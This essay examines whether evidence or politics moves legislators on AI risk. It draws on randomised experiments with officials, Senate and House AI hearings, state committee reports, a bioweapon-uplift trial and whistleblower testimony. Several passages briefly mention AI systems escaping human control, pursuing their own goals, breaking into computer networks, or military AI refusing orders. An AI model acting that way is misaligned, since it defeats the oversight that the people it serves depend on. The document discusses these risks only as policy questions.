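A campaign group that can make voting for a safety bill politically damaging does not need to convince legislators that the risk is small. But the amount a group spends does not show how many votes it changed. Donors often support people who already agree with them, and companies spend more when a law looks likely, so heavy spending against a bill can be a sign that its supporters are winning.

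### What party and interest leave unexplained

Party and interest explain well who testifies, which studies people cite and how sponsors present a bill. They are worse at explaining why legislators in both parties sometimes move together within weeks. Estes Kefauver's drug bill was struggling until the Washington Post reported on thalidomide in July 1962. That October both houses passed a version of it unanimously, though the members, parties and drug companies had not changed.

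Something similar happened on a smaller scale in Idaho, where a representative of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, told legislators about a 2017 lawsuit over the state's use of an algorithm in decisions about Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. The case interested some legislators who had earlier opposed the bill on pretrial software. Their party had not changed, but they now had an example of an algorithm causing trouble for their own state.

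Someone who thinks that politics decides can reply that these events changed the politics. After the thalidomide story, a vote against safer drugs would have been hard to defend in that November's elections. This is probably right, but evidence of harm was then still one of the causes, even if it reached members through their voters. The reply can also explain any result, because if members change their minds after new evidence, the politics must have shifted, and if they don't, it must have stayed the same. To separate the effect of evidence from that of politics, a researcher would have to run an experiment that varies only the evidence and keeps legislators' party and interests fixed.

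## Whether legislators change their minds when given evidence

When researchers randomly choose which officials receive evidence, any later difference between the groups probably comes from the evidence rather than from party, district or seniority. If politics decides what legislators do, there should be almost no difference. There should be one if a credible warning can be enough to persuade legislators, or if they must see a danger first. The view that harm persuades legislators could be true even without a difference, because a disaster can also influence them by angering voters.

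The experiments measure responses at different stages. Some count clicks on an email, which are a sign of attention. Others survey officials' opinions, and a few record what officials did about a real bill or policy.

### An email about AI

The experiment closest to AI risk took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. Schiff and Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislative offices, and published the results in 2023 as *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*.

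Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. The emails contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, background on the think tank. Each kind came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and the other about ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Another was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China. Every email also invited the office to a webinar on AI for state legislators. The researchers recorded whether anyone clicked through to the material, registered for the webinar, or attended it.

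Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control email, and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers concluded that stories worked as well as expert information, which surprised them because AI is a technical subject.

These percentages are relative, so the number of offices behind them depends on how many engaged with the control email. Suppose 5% did, and each of the three kinds of content went to about 2,430 offices. About 122 offices would then have engaged with the control email, 156 with the expert information and 163 with a story. If only 1% engaged with the control email, about 7 more offices would have engaged with expert information than with the control, and about 8 more with a story. In either case, most offices would have ignored the email, and only a handful more would have engaged with a story than with expert information.

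Offices engaged equally with the economic and ethical versions, regardless of party. This differs from Schiff's study of Twitter, in which members of Congress followed public discussion of innovation but not, to any significant degree, discussion of ethics. The experiment is better evidence of cause, although state legislators may differ from members of Congress. Offices in states that had not yet passed a law on AI were more likely to respond, and so were those in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. The second finding suggests that the legislatures that know least are harder to inform by email, since they tend to have the fewest staff.

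A click shows only that somebody in the office was curious, and that person may have been an aide or an opponent looking for arguments. The experiment also can't show whether incidents work better than forecasts. The researchers counted both the Williams case and rivalry with China as stories, but only the Williams case is an incident.

### Why stories do not always work

Experiments on other topics suggest that the effect of a story depends on who tells it. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials of emails about addiction, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 messages. Legislators clicked on the fact sheet more often when senders described their own experience of substance use or their reasons for studying it. Telling someone else's story did not help, and sometimes reduced engagement. A bereaved parent's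 story may therefore work better when the parent tells it, and an AI researcher may do better to explain how he or she came to worry about AI than to retell the parent's story.

*When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that stories could undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. In four email trials on climate change, with more than 6,600 messages in each, a plain message drew more clicks on a fact sheet than versions that used emotional language, emphasised numbers or appealed to what others were doing.

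In *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails* (2022), state cost figures increased legislators' engagement with emails about harmful childhood experiences, but only among Democrats. Researchers sent each legislator two emails, two weeks apart. They randomly assigned a third of the legislators to receive state figures on how common the experiences were and what they cost public services, a third to receive only the state figures on how common they were, and the rest to receive national figures without costs.

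These results make it hard to recommend a format for an email about AI. They compare ways of getting a busy reader's attention, and the differences seem to depend on the subject, the sender and the reader's party.

### Opinions in surveys

*Do Policymakers Listen To Experts?* (Lee, 2021) tested the next stage, belief, with 690 state and local officials and legislative aides in the United States. It covered three disputes in which the expert finding suits one party better than the other: whether needle exchanges, which give drug users clean needles, increase drug use, whether genetically modified food is safe, and whether rent control makes affordable housing more available. The study randomly selected which participants read a sentence reporting what experts at several universities had concluded, for example that needle exchanges do not increase drug use. Participants then estimated how many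 experts agreed and gave their own view of the policy on a seven-point scale.

Lee converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher number means closer agreement with the expert finding. Reading the sentence moved policy views by 0.04 on needle exchanges, 0.08 on genetically modified food and 0.09 on rent control. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.03, a measure of how much it would vary by chance. An effect usually needs to be about twice its standard error to be distinguishable from zero, so only the effects on genetically modified food and rent control meet that threshold. Those two effects are about half a step on the seven-point scale.

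The officials' estimates of expert opinion moved by 0.08 to 0.14. On needle exchanges and rent control, they accepted what they were told about expert opinion more readily than they changed their own policy positions. This is reasonable, since someone can believe that clean needles don't increase drug use and still object to handing them out.

Republicans and Democrats moved by similar amounts, which suggests that officials did not accept only evidence that suited them. But the evidence closed little of the distance between the parties. Among officials who had not read the sentence, Republicans were 0.29 below Democrats in their support for needle exchanges, about seven times the effect of reading it. There is also some sign of bias. When Lee counted only whether officials sided with the experts, the rent control finding, which suited Republicans, increased agreement by 16 percentage points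 more among Republicans than among Democrats, with a standard error of 7 points. He notes that many officials in the party a finding suited already held the most favourable view and could not move further, so the similar averages do not rule out bias.

Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran Lee's analysis and obtained nearly the same results, with minor inconsistencies. This checks Lee's calculations, but a new sample of officials could still produce different results, especially since those who answered his survey came from places somewhat less favourable to Donald Trump than the typical district.

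A more recent online experiment with 232 elected local officials, including mayors and school board members, varied the quality of the evidence. Daniel Bergan and three colleagues describe it in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* Each official read about two of four policies. Conservatives tend to like two of the four, and liberals the other two. The evidence was randomly chosen to be either strong, meaning several studies with large samples, or weak, meaning one small study or an anecdote. For cash payments to poor families, the strong version summarised reviews showing that the payments do not reduce work, and the weak version cited a local news report about one programme in Birmingham, Alabama.

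Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, roughly double the larger effects in Lee's survey. Weak evidence barely changed it. The sample is small, and people who agree to take a survey about evidence may be unusually willing to consider it.

Taken with the AI emails, this suggests that anecdotes are better at getting attention than at changing opinions. Offices that received the emails clicked on a story as readily as on expert information, but officials in the other experiment hardly changed their view of the policy after reading an anecdote. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this. Still, someone with a story about an AI system going wrong might expect it to get them a meeting and then need firmer evidence once there.

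### Evidence that officials do not want to believe

Results from Denmark are less encouraging. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2019) reports survey experiments with 954 Danish politicians. The politicians saw user satisfaction figures for two providers of a service and were asked which had done better. Some saw neutral labels, while others learned that one provider was public and the other private, a subject on which the Danish left and right disagree.

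Politicians were more likely to misread the labelled figures when the correct answer went against their views. The researchers expected additional evidence to eventually overcome this, but politicians given more evidence relied more on what they already thought.

The Danish and American results may be compatible. Lee's officials read a conclusion that experts had already reached, and had only to decide whether to trust it. The Danish politicians had to interpret figures themselves, so their preferences could affect their conclusions more. The question was also central to their politics. If this is right, showing legislators a table of benchmark scores is riskier than having someone both parties trust state plainly what the scores mean, because each member will interpret the table in his or her own way. Adding more test results would not necessarily solve this problem.

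### Briefings on live bills

In *Legislating while Learning* (2018), Adam Zelizer measured what legislators did as well as what they thought. In 2015, while a doctoral student at Columbia University, he became an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus of an unnamed southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 pending bills and randomly assigned four of them to each of 76 legislators. He handed each legislator a one-page report on every assigned bill, covering the problem, current law, the proposed change and the cost. One bill would have helped students training as military officers, whose additional courses used up the credit limit on their state scholarships. He told them that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills, and he left out the views of lobbyists and party leaders.

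All 76 legislators agreed to meet, and Zelizer briefed 74 of them in person. He then checked which legislators cosponsored each bill, meaning they publicly added their names in support. The 76 legislators and 16 bills made 1,216 legislator-bill pairs.

| | Pairings | Cosponsored | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator briefed on the bill | 304 | 41 | 13.5% |
| Legislator not briefed on the bill | 912 | 74 | 8.1% |

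The cosponsorship rate was 5.4 percentage points higher for briefed pairings (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6). At the lower rate, the briefed pairings would have produced about 25 cosponsorships instead of 41, so the briefings gained about 16, or one for every 19 bills explained. The gain is modest, but a single intern with a page of facts achieved it in three weeks.

One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, which Zelizer criticized in his briefing. Among legislators he had not briefed, 78% cosponsored the bill and 93% voted for it after the sponsor corrected the mistake. Both rates were about 16 or 17 percentage points lower among those he had briefed. So the briefings did more than remind legislators that a bill existed. However, Zelizer singled out this bill after seeing the results, and the cosponsorship difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

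The briefings worked mainly on legislators who had often cosponsored other bills by the same sponsor. Among legislators with an average record of doing so, cosponsorship rose from 5.1% to 10.7%. Among those with little such record it hardly changed, so the briefings widened the gap between likely supporters and everyone else. This fits Carol Weiss's view that people use research when they are already inclined to agree with it. But many of those who signed would not have done so without the briefing, so inclination alone was not enough.

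Zelizer repeated the experiment in 2016 to see whether information spread between legislators. They shared offices, so he could compare members whose office mates had received a briefing with those whose office mates had not. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), he put the effect on an office mate at about 60% of the direct effect. In the same programme, Christian Fong of the University of Michigan described a similar effect in Congress. When a member joins a committee partway through a session, colleagues who often cosponsor that member's bills vote with him or her about four more times over the session. Fong's result suggests that explaining a technical risk to one respected member may reach several others, though it does not come from a randomised experiment.

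Losing a source of information may matter too. Before Zelizer arrived, the legislature had abolished its joint committee on veterans. The median House member cosponsored 12.5% of veterans' bills in the last session with the committee and 4.7% in the next. Cosponsorship of other bills did not fall similarly. The drop may have other causes, as may the changes in testimony after Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment.

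Evidence can also change policy. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn research results, changed their beliefs when they heard them, and valued large studies more than small ones. In another, researchers told randomly chosen mayors about evidence that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes, which made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. This effect is probably near the upper end of what information alone can do, because a mayor can order a letter without winning a vote in two chambers, and few people will campaign against it.

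### What the experiments leave out

| Experiment | Who took part | What differed by chance | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | About 7,300 state legislative offices | Story, expert information or background | More clicks and webinar interest, by 28 to 34% |
| Lee | 690 state and local officials and aides | A sentence on expert findings | Views moved up to half a step out of seven |
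| Good Authority | 232 local officials | Strong or weak evidence | Strong evidence moved views about one step out of seven |
| Baekgaard and colleagues | 954 Danish politicians | Labels on figures, amount of evidence | Politicians misread unwelcome figures |
| Zelizer | 76 state legislators | In-person briefings on live bills | Cosponsorship rose from 8.1% to 13.5% |
| Hjort and colleagues | Officials in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities | Research on a cheap policy | Adoption rose by 10 points |

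These experiments make it hard to maintain that evidence never changes what legislators think or do. They are still consistent with a more moderate version of the political view, in which evidence has small effects that are largest when legislators already lean toward the position it supports and nobody is opposing that position.

Veterans' bills are an easy case for persuasion, because none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans and only one of the 16 bills drew any votes against it. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on a subject as contested as health insurance reform. AI companies spend heavily on lobbying, so a legislator who hears about an AI danger may hear a rebuttal the same day, and none of these experiments included rebuttals.

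These findings offer even less evidence about catastrophic risks. Lee could tell officials that experts had reached a conclusion about needle exchanges, because cities had run the programmes and researchers had studied them. No such record exists for an AI system that escapes human control. The evidence consists of forecasts, tests and small incidents, and the experts disagree. Officials who defer to a settled finding may treat a disputed forecast differently, perhaps more the way the Danish politicians treated their figures.

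The other gap is in evidence about votes. The flawed veterans' bill is one case in which information seems to have changed them. *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (Butler and Nickerson, 2011) reports another. Randomly chosen New Mexico legislators received the results of a poll in their own districts on a spending proposal, and they were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. The poll was evidence about voters rather than the policy, which fits the political view well. For a campaigner with little time, a local poll on AI may be worth taking to a meeting along with the test scores.

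The AI result may also be weaker now. The emails went out when few state legislators had a settled position on AI, and Jacobson and colleagues argue that the subject has become more partisan since 2022. Timing is a problem for surveys too, because they usually record an opinion minutes after the official has read the evidence, while a bill may not come to a vote until months later.

### An experiment that could settle the question

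A researcher could compare incidents, demonstrations, scores and forecasts directly by giving groups of legislators different evidence about the same danger. Suppose a state is considering a bill that would require AI developers to test whether their models can break into computer networks. One group would hear about a real break-in that used AI. A second would watch a recording of a model entering a simulated hospital network, a third would see how often models succeeded and at what cost, and a fourth would hear a specialist's forecast. A control group would hear only what the bill does.

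The same person would have to give all the briefings, at the same length, to separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the speaker. Half of each group would also meet an opponent of the bill. The researcher would ask members privately, before the briefing and again some months later, how likely they thought the danger was. The researcher would also record their requests for more information, public statements, cosponsorship and votes, to cover every stage from paying attention to the issue to voting on the bill.

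The difficulty is size. Comparing two kinds of evidence takes many more briefings than comparing a briefing with nothing, because both kinds probably have some effect. A standard approximation for the number of briefings needed in each group is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the cosponsorship rates in the two groups. The 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level. Suppose that demonstrations match Zelizer's 13.5%, and that forecasts do half as well against the same baseline, giving 10.8%. Then n is about 2,300, and four kinds of evidence would need about 9,200 briefings before counting the control group. Zelizer's first experiment had 304. If each legislator heard about four separate AI bills, the researcher would have to meet about 2,300 legislators, nearly a third of all those in the fifty states. Congress has only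 535 voting members, so an experiment there could detect only very large differences.

Members also talk to each other. If a briefing affects an office mate 60% as much as the person who received it, the control group will soon hear some of the evidence, and the study will underestimate the briefings' effect. The researcher could assign whole offices or whole states to each kind of evidence, but that would require even more participants.

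A smaller version of the study, measuring mainly legislators' private beliefs, would be practical because beliefs are easier to change than cosponsorship and a survey can detect small changes in them. It would show which evidence makes legislators take a danger seriously, but not which evidence gets a law passed.

Even the full experiment would understate how much incidents persuade legislators. A researcher can choose which legislators hear about a break-in at a hospital, but not whether their constituents were patients there or whether the story led the news for a week.

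## What AI hearing records show

Hearing records show which kinds of evidence legislators hear about AI and which kinds they take up in their questions, but unlike an experiment, they can't isolate what persuaded anyone.

### Six Senate hearings

Between May 2023 and September 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on the oversight of AI. Richard Blumenthal, the chair, opened the first with a clone of his own voice. Josh Hawley was the senior Republican. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied all six hearings, which heard 21 witnesses over 15 hours. She sorted the witnesses by employer and looked for recurring ideas in their testimony, marking passages that were mostly about three lines long.

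She found that industry witnesses kept raising three ideas that senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it in line with American values.

The claims about benefits were mostly predictions. Sam Altman told the senators that OpenAI's tools might one day help with climate change and cancer, but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. Some academics made large claims too. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, estimated that AI as capable as a person would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Leach calculates that this is 222 times the value of the American stock market, and notes that Russell did not explain where the figure came from.

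The idea that AI is unstoppable probably matters most for legislation, because it makes some remedies look pointless. Blumenthal compared AI to a gold rush and said about a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Two of that day's witnesses, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, had signed a public letter asking for a pause.

Leach concludes that these ideas took the place of evidence. In her view, they helped the industry argue for light regulation and drew attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and heavy energy use.

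Leach's quotations show that senators and industry witnesses talked about AI in similar ways, but they are weaker evidence that the senators learned to talk this way from the industry. Cory Booker of New Jersey said at the first hearing that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle. Nvidia's chief scientist, the industry witness Leach quotes using the same image, did not testify until the third. Just before his remark about curing cancer, Blumenthal also said of AI's benefits that "we haven't really talked about them much", which would be odd if talk of benefits was dominating the hearings.

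Leach writes that ten of sixteen participants represented industry, but her appendix lists 21 people. It labels eight of them simply as industry, three as industry and something else, and two as formerly industry, so industry's share of the witnesses ranges from 38% to 62%, depending on which labels one counts. Three of the eight ran small companies that work on fake audio and video, and their interests differ from OpenAI's.

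Leach also coded the testimony alone, so nobody tested whether a second reader would have found the same themes. She set out to find ideas that rested on faith in technological progress or on the industry's view of the public interest. Warnings of catastrophe take up a good deal of these hearings, but she gives them no theme of their own and does not count how often each idea came up, so her study cannot show whether the promises outweighed the warnings.

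Her study is also limited to one subcommittee, whose two leaders were already writing rules for AI. Other committees have been less worried, or worried about something else. A witness from the R Street Institute, a think tank that argues for light regulation, testified at three House hearings in the spring of 2025, on competition with China, the growing number of state AI laws, and the government's own use of AI. The release of a cheap and capable model by a Chinese company, DeepSeek, prompted the hearing on China. Some policymakers called the release a "Sputnik moment". It hurt nobody, but it worked rather like a focusing event, raising fears of falling behind.

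At a House hearing on AI and biological security that December, Dan Crenshaw of Texas said witnesses had talked a lot about scary uses of AI and asked, "What about the good parts?", according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025). Committees can also set a hearing's tone before anyone speaks through their choice of topic. The House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026), on 1 December, was about how AI is improving American lives. The next hearing on the House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* page, set for 10 December, is about the country's readiness for a major incident.

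### Eighteen state reports

Committees sometimes write down what they took from their witnesses. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and 18 of those had published a report. The researchers scored how fully each report covered AI's benefits and risks in nine areas, such as health and transport. A report got no points for leaving the subject out, one for a passing mention and two for a real discussion, so the 18 reports together could earn at most 36 points for each area.

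The committees gave more attention to benefits than to risks in nearly every area. They scored 30 points on benefits and 21 on risks for government services, and 23 on benefits and 17 on risks for health. None mentioned risks in agriculture.

The researchers then compared the risks in the state reports with those in the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that draws on 65 documents classifying AI risks.

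| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| AI working less well for some groups of people | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

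For cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, Migineishvili and colleagues give 13% in their text and 16% in their table. The count was probably three of 18 reports, or 16.7%, since no whole number out of 18 comes to 13%. The gap is large with either figure.

Some of the gap arises because the researchers compared the committees' work with documents whose purpose is to list AI's risks, while state committees have other duties. State governments also buy software and run schools, but they do not defend the country against biological weapons. Most of the committees reported between 2023 and 2025, before AI models could break into well-built test networks.

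Even so, the pattern is what the harm view would predict. People had documented biased hiring tools and AI systems that made up facts for years, so a committee could ask for examples and get them, but nobody could show a committee an AI system that had escaped human control. If members of these committees had heard warnings about loss of control, they did not think them worth mentioning.

The choice of advisers may also have mattered. New Jersey's committee heard from 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. The committees often made general recommendations for more public education about AI, risk assessments and further study. Vermont's committee recommended no new state regulation.

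### A forecast about biological weapons

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee alongside Bengio and Russell (Digital Watch, *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI*, 2023). He said that Anthropic had worked with biosecurity specialists for six months and found that AI models could already supply, though incompletely and unreliably, some of the knowledge for making a biological weapon that people cannot get from search engines or textbooks. If progress continued, he saw a substantial risk that in two to three years models would fill in all the missing pieces, enabling many more people to carry out a large attack.

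This warning was more useful than most because he named an ability and a period, July 2025 to July 2026. But he gave no probability, and the senators could not check Anthropic's findings for themselves.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial that took place right at the start of that period. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use AI models or only the internet. They worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic code. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it, a difference that is not statistically significant.

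So if Amodei meant that a complete beginner could follow a chatbot's instructions to a finished virus by the summer of 2025, he was wrong, or at least early. But the trial was small, so its result rules out less than it seems to. Only four AI users and five people in the internet group finished, and two more successes among the AI users would have reversed the order. By the same approximation used to estimate how many briefings an experiment on legislators would need, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the internet group's success rate, and this one had about 77. The AI users also did better at growing cells, one of the separate tasks. 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

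The trial also tested beginners, while Amodei spoke of many more actors, which would include biology graduates who lack one or two skills. Help that is useless to a beginner might be enough for such a graduate. The models that participants used in mid-2025 were a year older than those available when his three years ended.

Anthropic's later judgements fit the forecast better. The company has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for new kinds. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November the company judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher one. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator on AI, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability.

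These judgements do not settle the matter either. The company that made the forecast also assessed the models, and a careful company may treat a model as dangerous because it cannot show that the model is safe. Company assessments also rely largely on tests of the model and expert opinion, rather than on trials that measure what people manage to do. Amodei was forecasting an ability, not an attack, and companies now try to block this kind of help, so a year without an attack would not refute him.

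The evidence is enough to reject the most alarming reading of the testimony for mid-2025. It doesn't establish whether the forecast as a whole came true, partly because the phrase "substantial risk" is compatible with either result. A senator could have asked Amodei in 2023 what probability he had in mind and what experiment would change his estimate.

### The insiders' hearing

Four people who had worked at or helped govern AI companies testified at the last of the six hearings, on 17 September 2024. Helen Toner had sat on OpenAI's board. William Saunders had spent three years on its technical staff, according to *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024). David Evan Harris had worked at Meta and Margaret Mitchell at Google.

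Their best evidence was what they had seen. In the transcript published by Hendrix, Saunders says that for long periods he and hundreds of other employees could have got round OpenAI's controls and stolen its most advanced models. He also says that departing staff would lose their shares in the company if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. Toner still owed OpenAI confidentiality, so she relied on incidents that the press had already reported. One was Microsoft's release of GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the approval of a safety board that it shared with OpenAI.

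Hawley used this evidence unusually directly, to check Altman's earlier testimony. He read out Altman's assurance to the subcommittee that OpenAI tested every new system extensively and brought in outside experts before releasing it, then asked Toner, "In your experience, is that accurate?" She said one could accurately describe the company's work that way, but the question was how much was enough and who decided. Hawley had said at the start that the insiders had less of a financial interest than the executives who had testified before them, which seems to be why he trusted them. He was also already hostile to the big technology companies, so the insiders' testimony fit what he expected.

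The senators showed less interest in forecasts. Saunders gave the only forecast with both a date and a number, at least a 10% chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years, or by about September 2027. Harris then said the date might not matter much to the senators. He had spent time with researchers who fear AI will wipe out humanity, and found that they wanted the same policies, such as legal liability and licensing, as people who worry about bias and fake images. Blumenthal agreed and said he wouldn't believe anyone who promised five or ten safe years.

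That was a reasonable way to avoid choosing between experts who disagreed. But he had not ignored forecasts altogether. Toner said that many people at AI companies expected human-level AI in 10 or 20 years and that some thought it could be as close as one to three. In his opening statement, Blumenthal had mentioned the longer estimate but then presented "one to three years" as the latest prediction. He repeated the striking part of this warning without its uncertainty, much as he had with Altman's hopes about cancer.

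Several other members asked about subjects they had their own bills on. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked about journalism and election fakes, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked about online privacy. Dick Durbin of Illinois asked whether the government had the expertise to regulate AI, and Harris referred him to the framework that Blumenthal and Hawley had already drafted. "I was hoping you would say that," Durbin replied. Ban and colleagues found that chairs use some hearings to build support for a proposal, and this hearing fits that finding fairly well.

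Plain language got a better reception than technical detail. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, written by someone who attended, says the testimony was full of analogies for lay listeners. Harris told the senators that technology companies compare regulators to a bear that eats the slowest runner, so each company only has to behave a little better than the worst. John Kennedy of Louisiana complained that "the American people don't understand what you're talking about" and admitted that he often didn't either. He kept asking what each proposed rule would require until he had an answer he could use.

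The hearing had some connection to a bill. Saunders asked for legal protection for employees who report a serious risk even when no law has been broken, because ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal acts and most of what worried him was legal. On 15 May 2025, Chuck Grassley of Iowa introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers reports of violations of law and of failures to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, health or national security (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Employees who suffer retaliation could get their job back and receive double their lost pay.

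The match is close, but Grassley was working on the problem before the hearing. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the same protection. The Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reported that by 2 August Grassley had written to OpenAI about whether it was silencing staff. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* says his office had also obtained a whistleblowers' letter to the financial regulator about the company's agreements. LawAI, a research group, traces the bill to the dispute over those agreements.

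The hearing put an existing case on the record. It is still some of the better evidence that insiders can move legislators to introduce a bill. The bill grew out of written exit agreements, so nobody had to accept a forecast to see that OpenAI was asking people to give up either their shares or their right to criticise it. One former researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Unlike the parents who later testified about chatbots, the insiders had no victims to present, but they could show what speaking out had cost them.

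Showing legislators this evidence has not been enough to get a law passed. Legisletter's *S. 1792* listed the bill as still in committee in June 2026, and in August Sayidali and colleagues were urging Congress to strengthen pending proposals.

### The House roundtable of April 2026

On 16 April 2026 two House Oversight subcommittees held a joint roundtable on AI and American power. *Burlison and Timmons Announce Roundtable* (Office of Rep. Eric Burlison, 2026) announced a discussion of how to use AI for American dominance and how Congress could remove obstacles to its growth. In his opening statement, Burlison, a Missouri Republican, spoke about what AI could do for manufacturing, farming, health care and defence (House Oversight Committee, *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity*, 2026).

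Robert Atkinson, who runs the technology think tank ITIF, argued in *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power* (2026) that if AI raised productivity growth by one percentage point a year, the American economy would be 22% larger by 2045 and the annual deficit $640 billion smaller. The 22% is an extra 1% a year compounded over 20 years, so it shows how much the added growth would be worth, not whether AI will produce it.

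*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report posted by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes many of the lawmakers as openly worried about Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had recently announced that it was limiting access to the model because of its ability to break into computer systems. Eli Crane of Arizona, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Atkinson did not think AI would kill everyone, but he said the government should seriously fund AI safety research.

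The question is striking because the organisers had not invited it. In the Senate, Blumenthal chose insiders as witnesses, and they raised the concerns he had called them to discuss. Here, members learned from the news about a company's statement on its own product, and that changed the subject of a meeting that two Republican chairmen had planned around growth. The question was also about extinction, and it came from a Republican, whose party is usually more willing to talk about competition with China.

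The article may make the hearing seem darker than it was, since reporters pick the liveliest remarks. It also reports that Burlison compared one company's automated factories to Star Trek and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Other members raised pornographic fakes, AI's electricity use, and military AI that might refuse an order. There is no sign that members agreed on which danger mattered most.

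No bill clearly came out of the roundtable. In June, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes it as one of a growing number of frameworks. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that a bipartisan bill followed in July, requiring audits and transparency reports from the developers of the most capable models. The account of the roundtable mentions neither Trahan nor Obernolte, and by then any member of Congress could read about Mythos without attending a roundtable.

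## What members and staff ask for in private

Few legislators will ask a basic question about AI in a televised hearing. They ask more freely in their own offices, but nobody publishes transcripts of those meetings, so most accounts come from the people who gave the briefings, many of whom were campaigning for a law at the time.

The largest set of briefings comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports giving 140 introductory briefings in the United Kingdom between September 2024 and February 2026. She met the parliamentarian in 126 and only staff in the other 14. About 42% of the lawmakers were MPs, 35% were members of the House of Lords, and 22% sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

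The American accounts are mostly about staff. Akash Wasil, then at the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional aides in May and June 2023. He describes them in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a published conversation with hath. Most of the aides were fairly junior, and they introduced him to two members of Congress.

Wasil and García Martínez both warn that these meetings are hard to judge because aides are too polite to tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time. So they looked for actions instead, such as an aide introducing a colleague or sharing a draft. The requests they and others report fall into five types: a basic explanation, a familiar example, a named authority, support from colleagues that lowers the political risk, and a draft remedy.

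### Basic explanation

Aides asked Wasil what a large language model is and how many companies build the most advanced AI. He had expected them to scoff at the idea of extinction, but he found busy people who had wanted to learn about AI and had not had time. García Martínez estimated in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she had met in Britain were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and not very good ones. The parliamentarians liked having somewhere to ask "silly questions".

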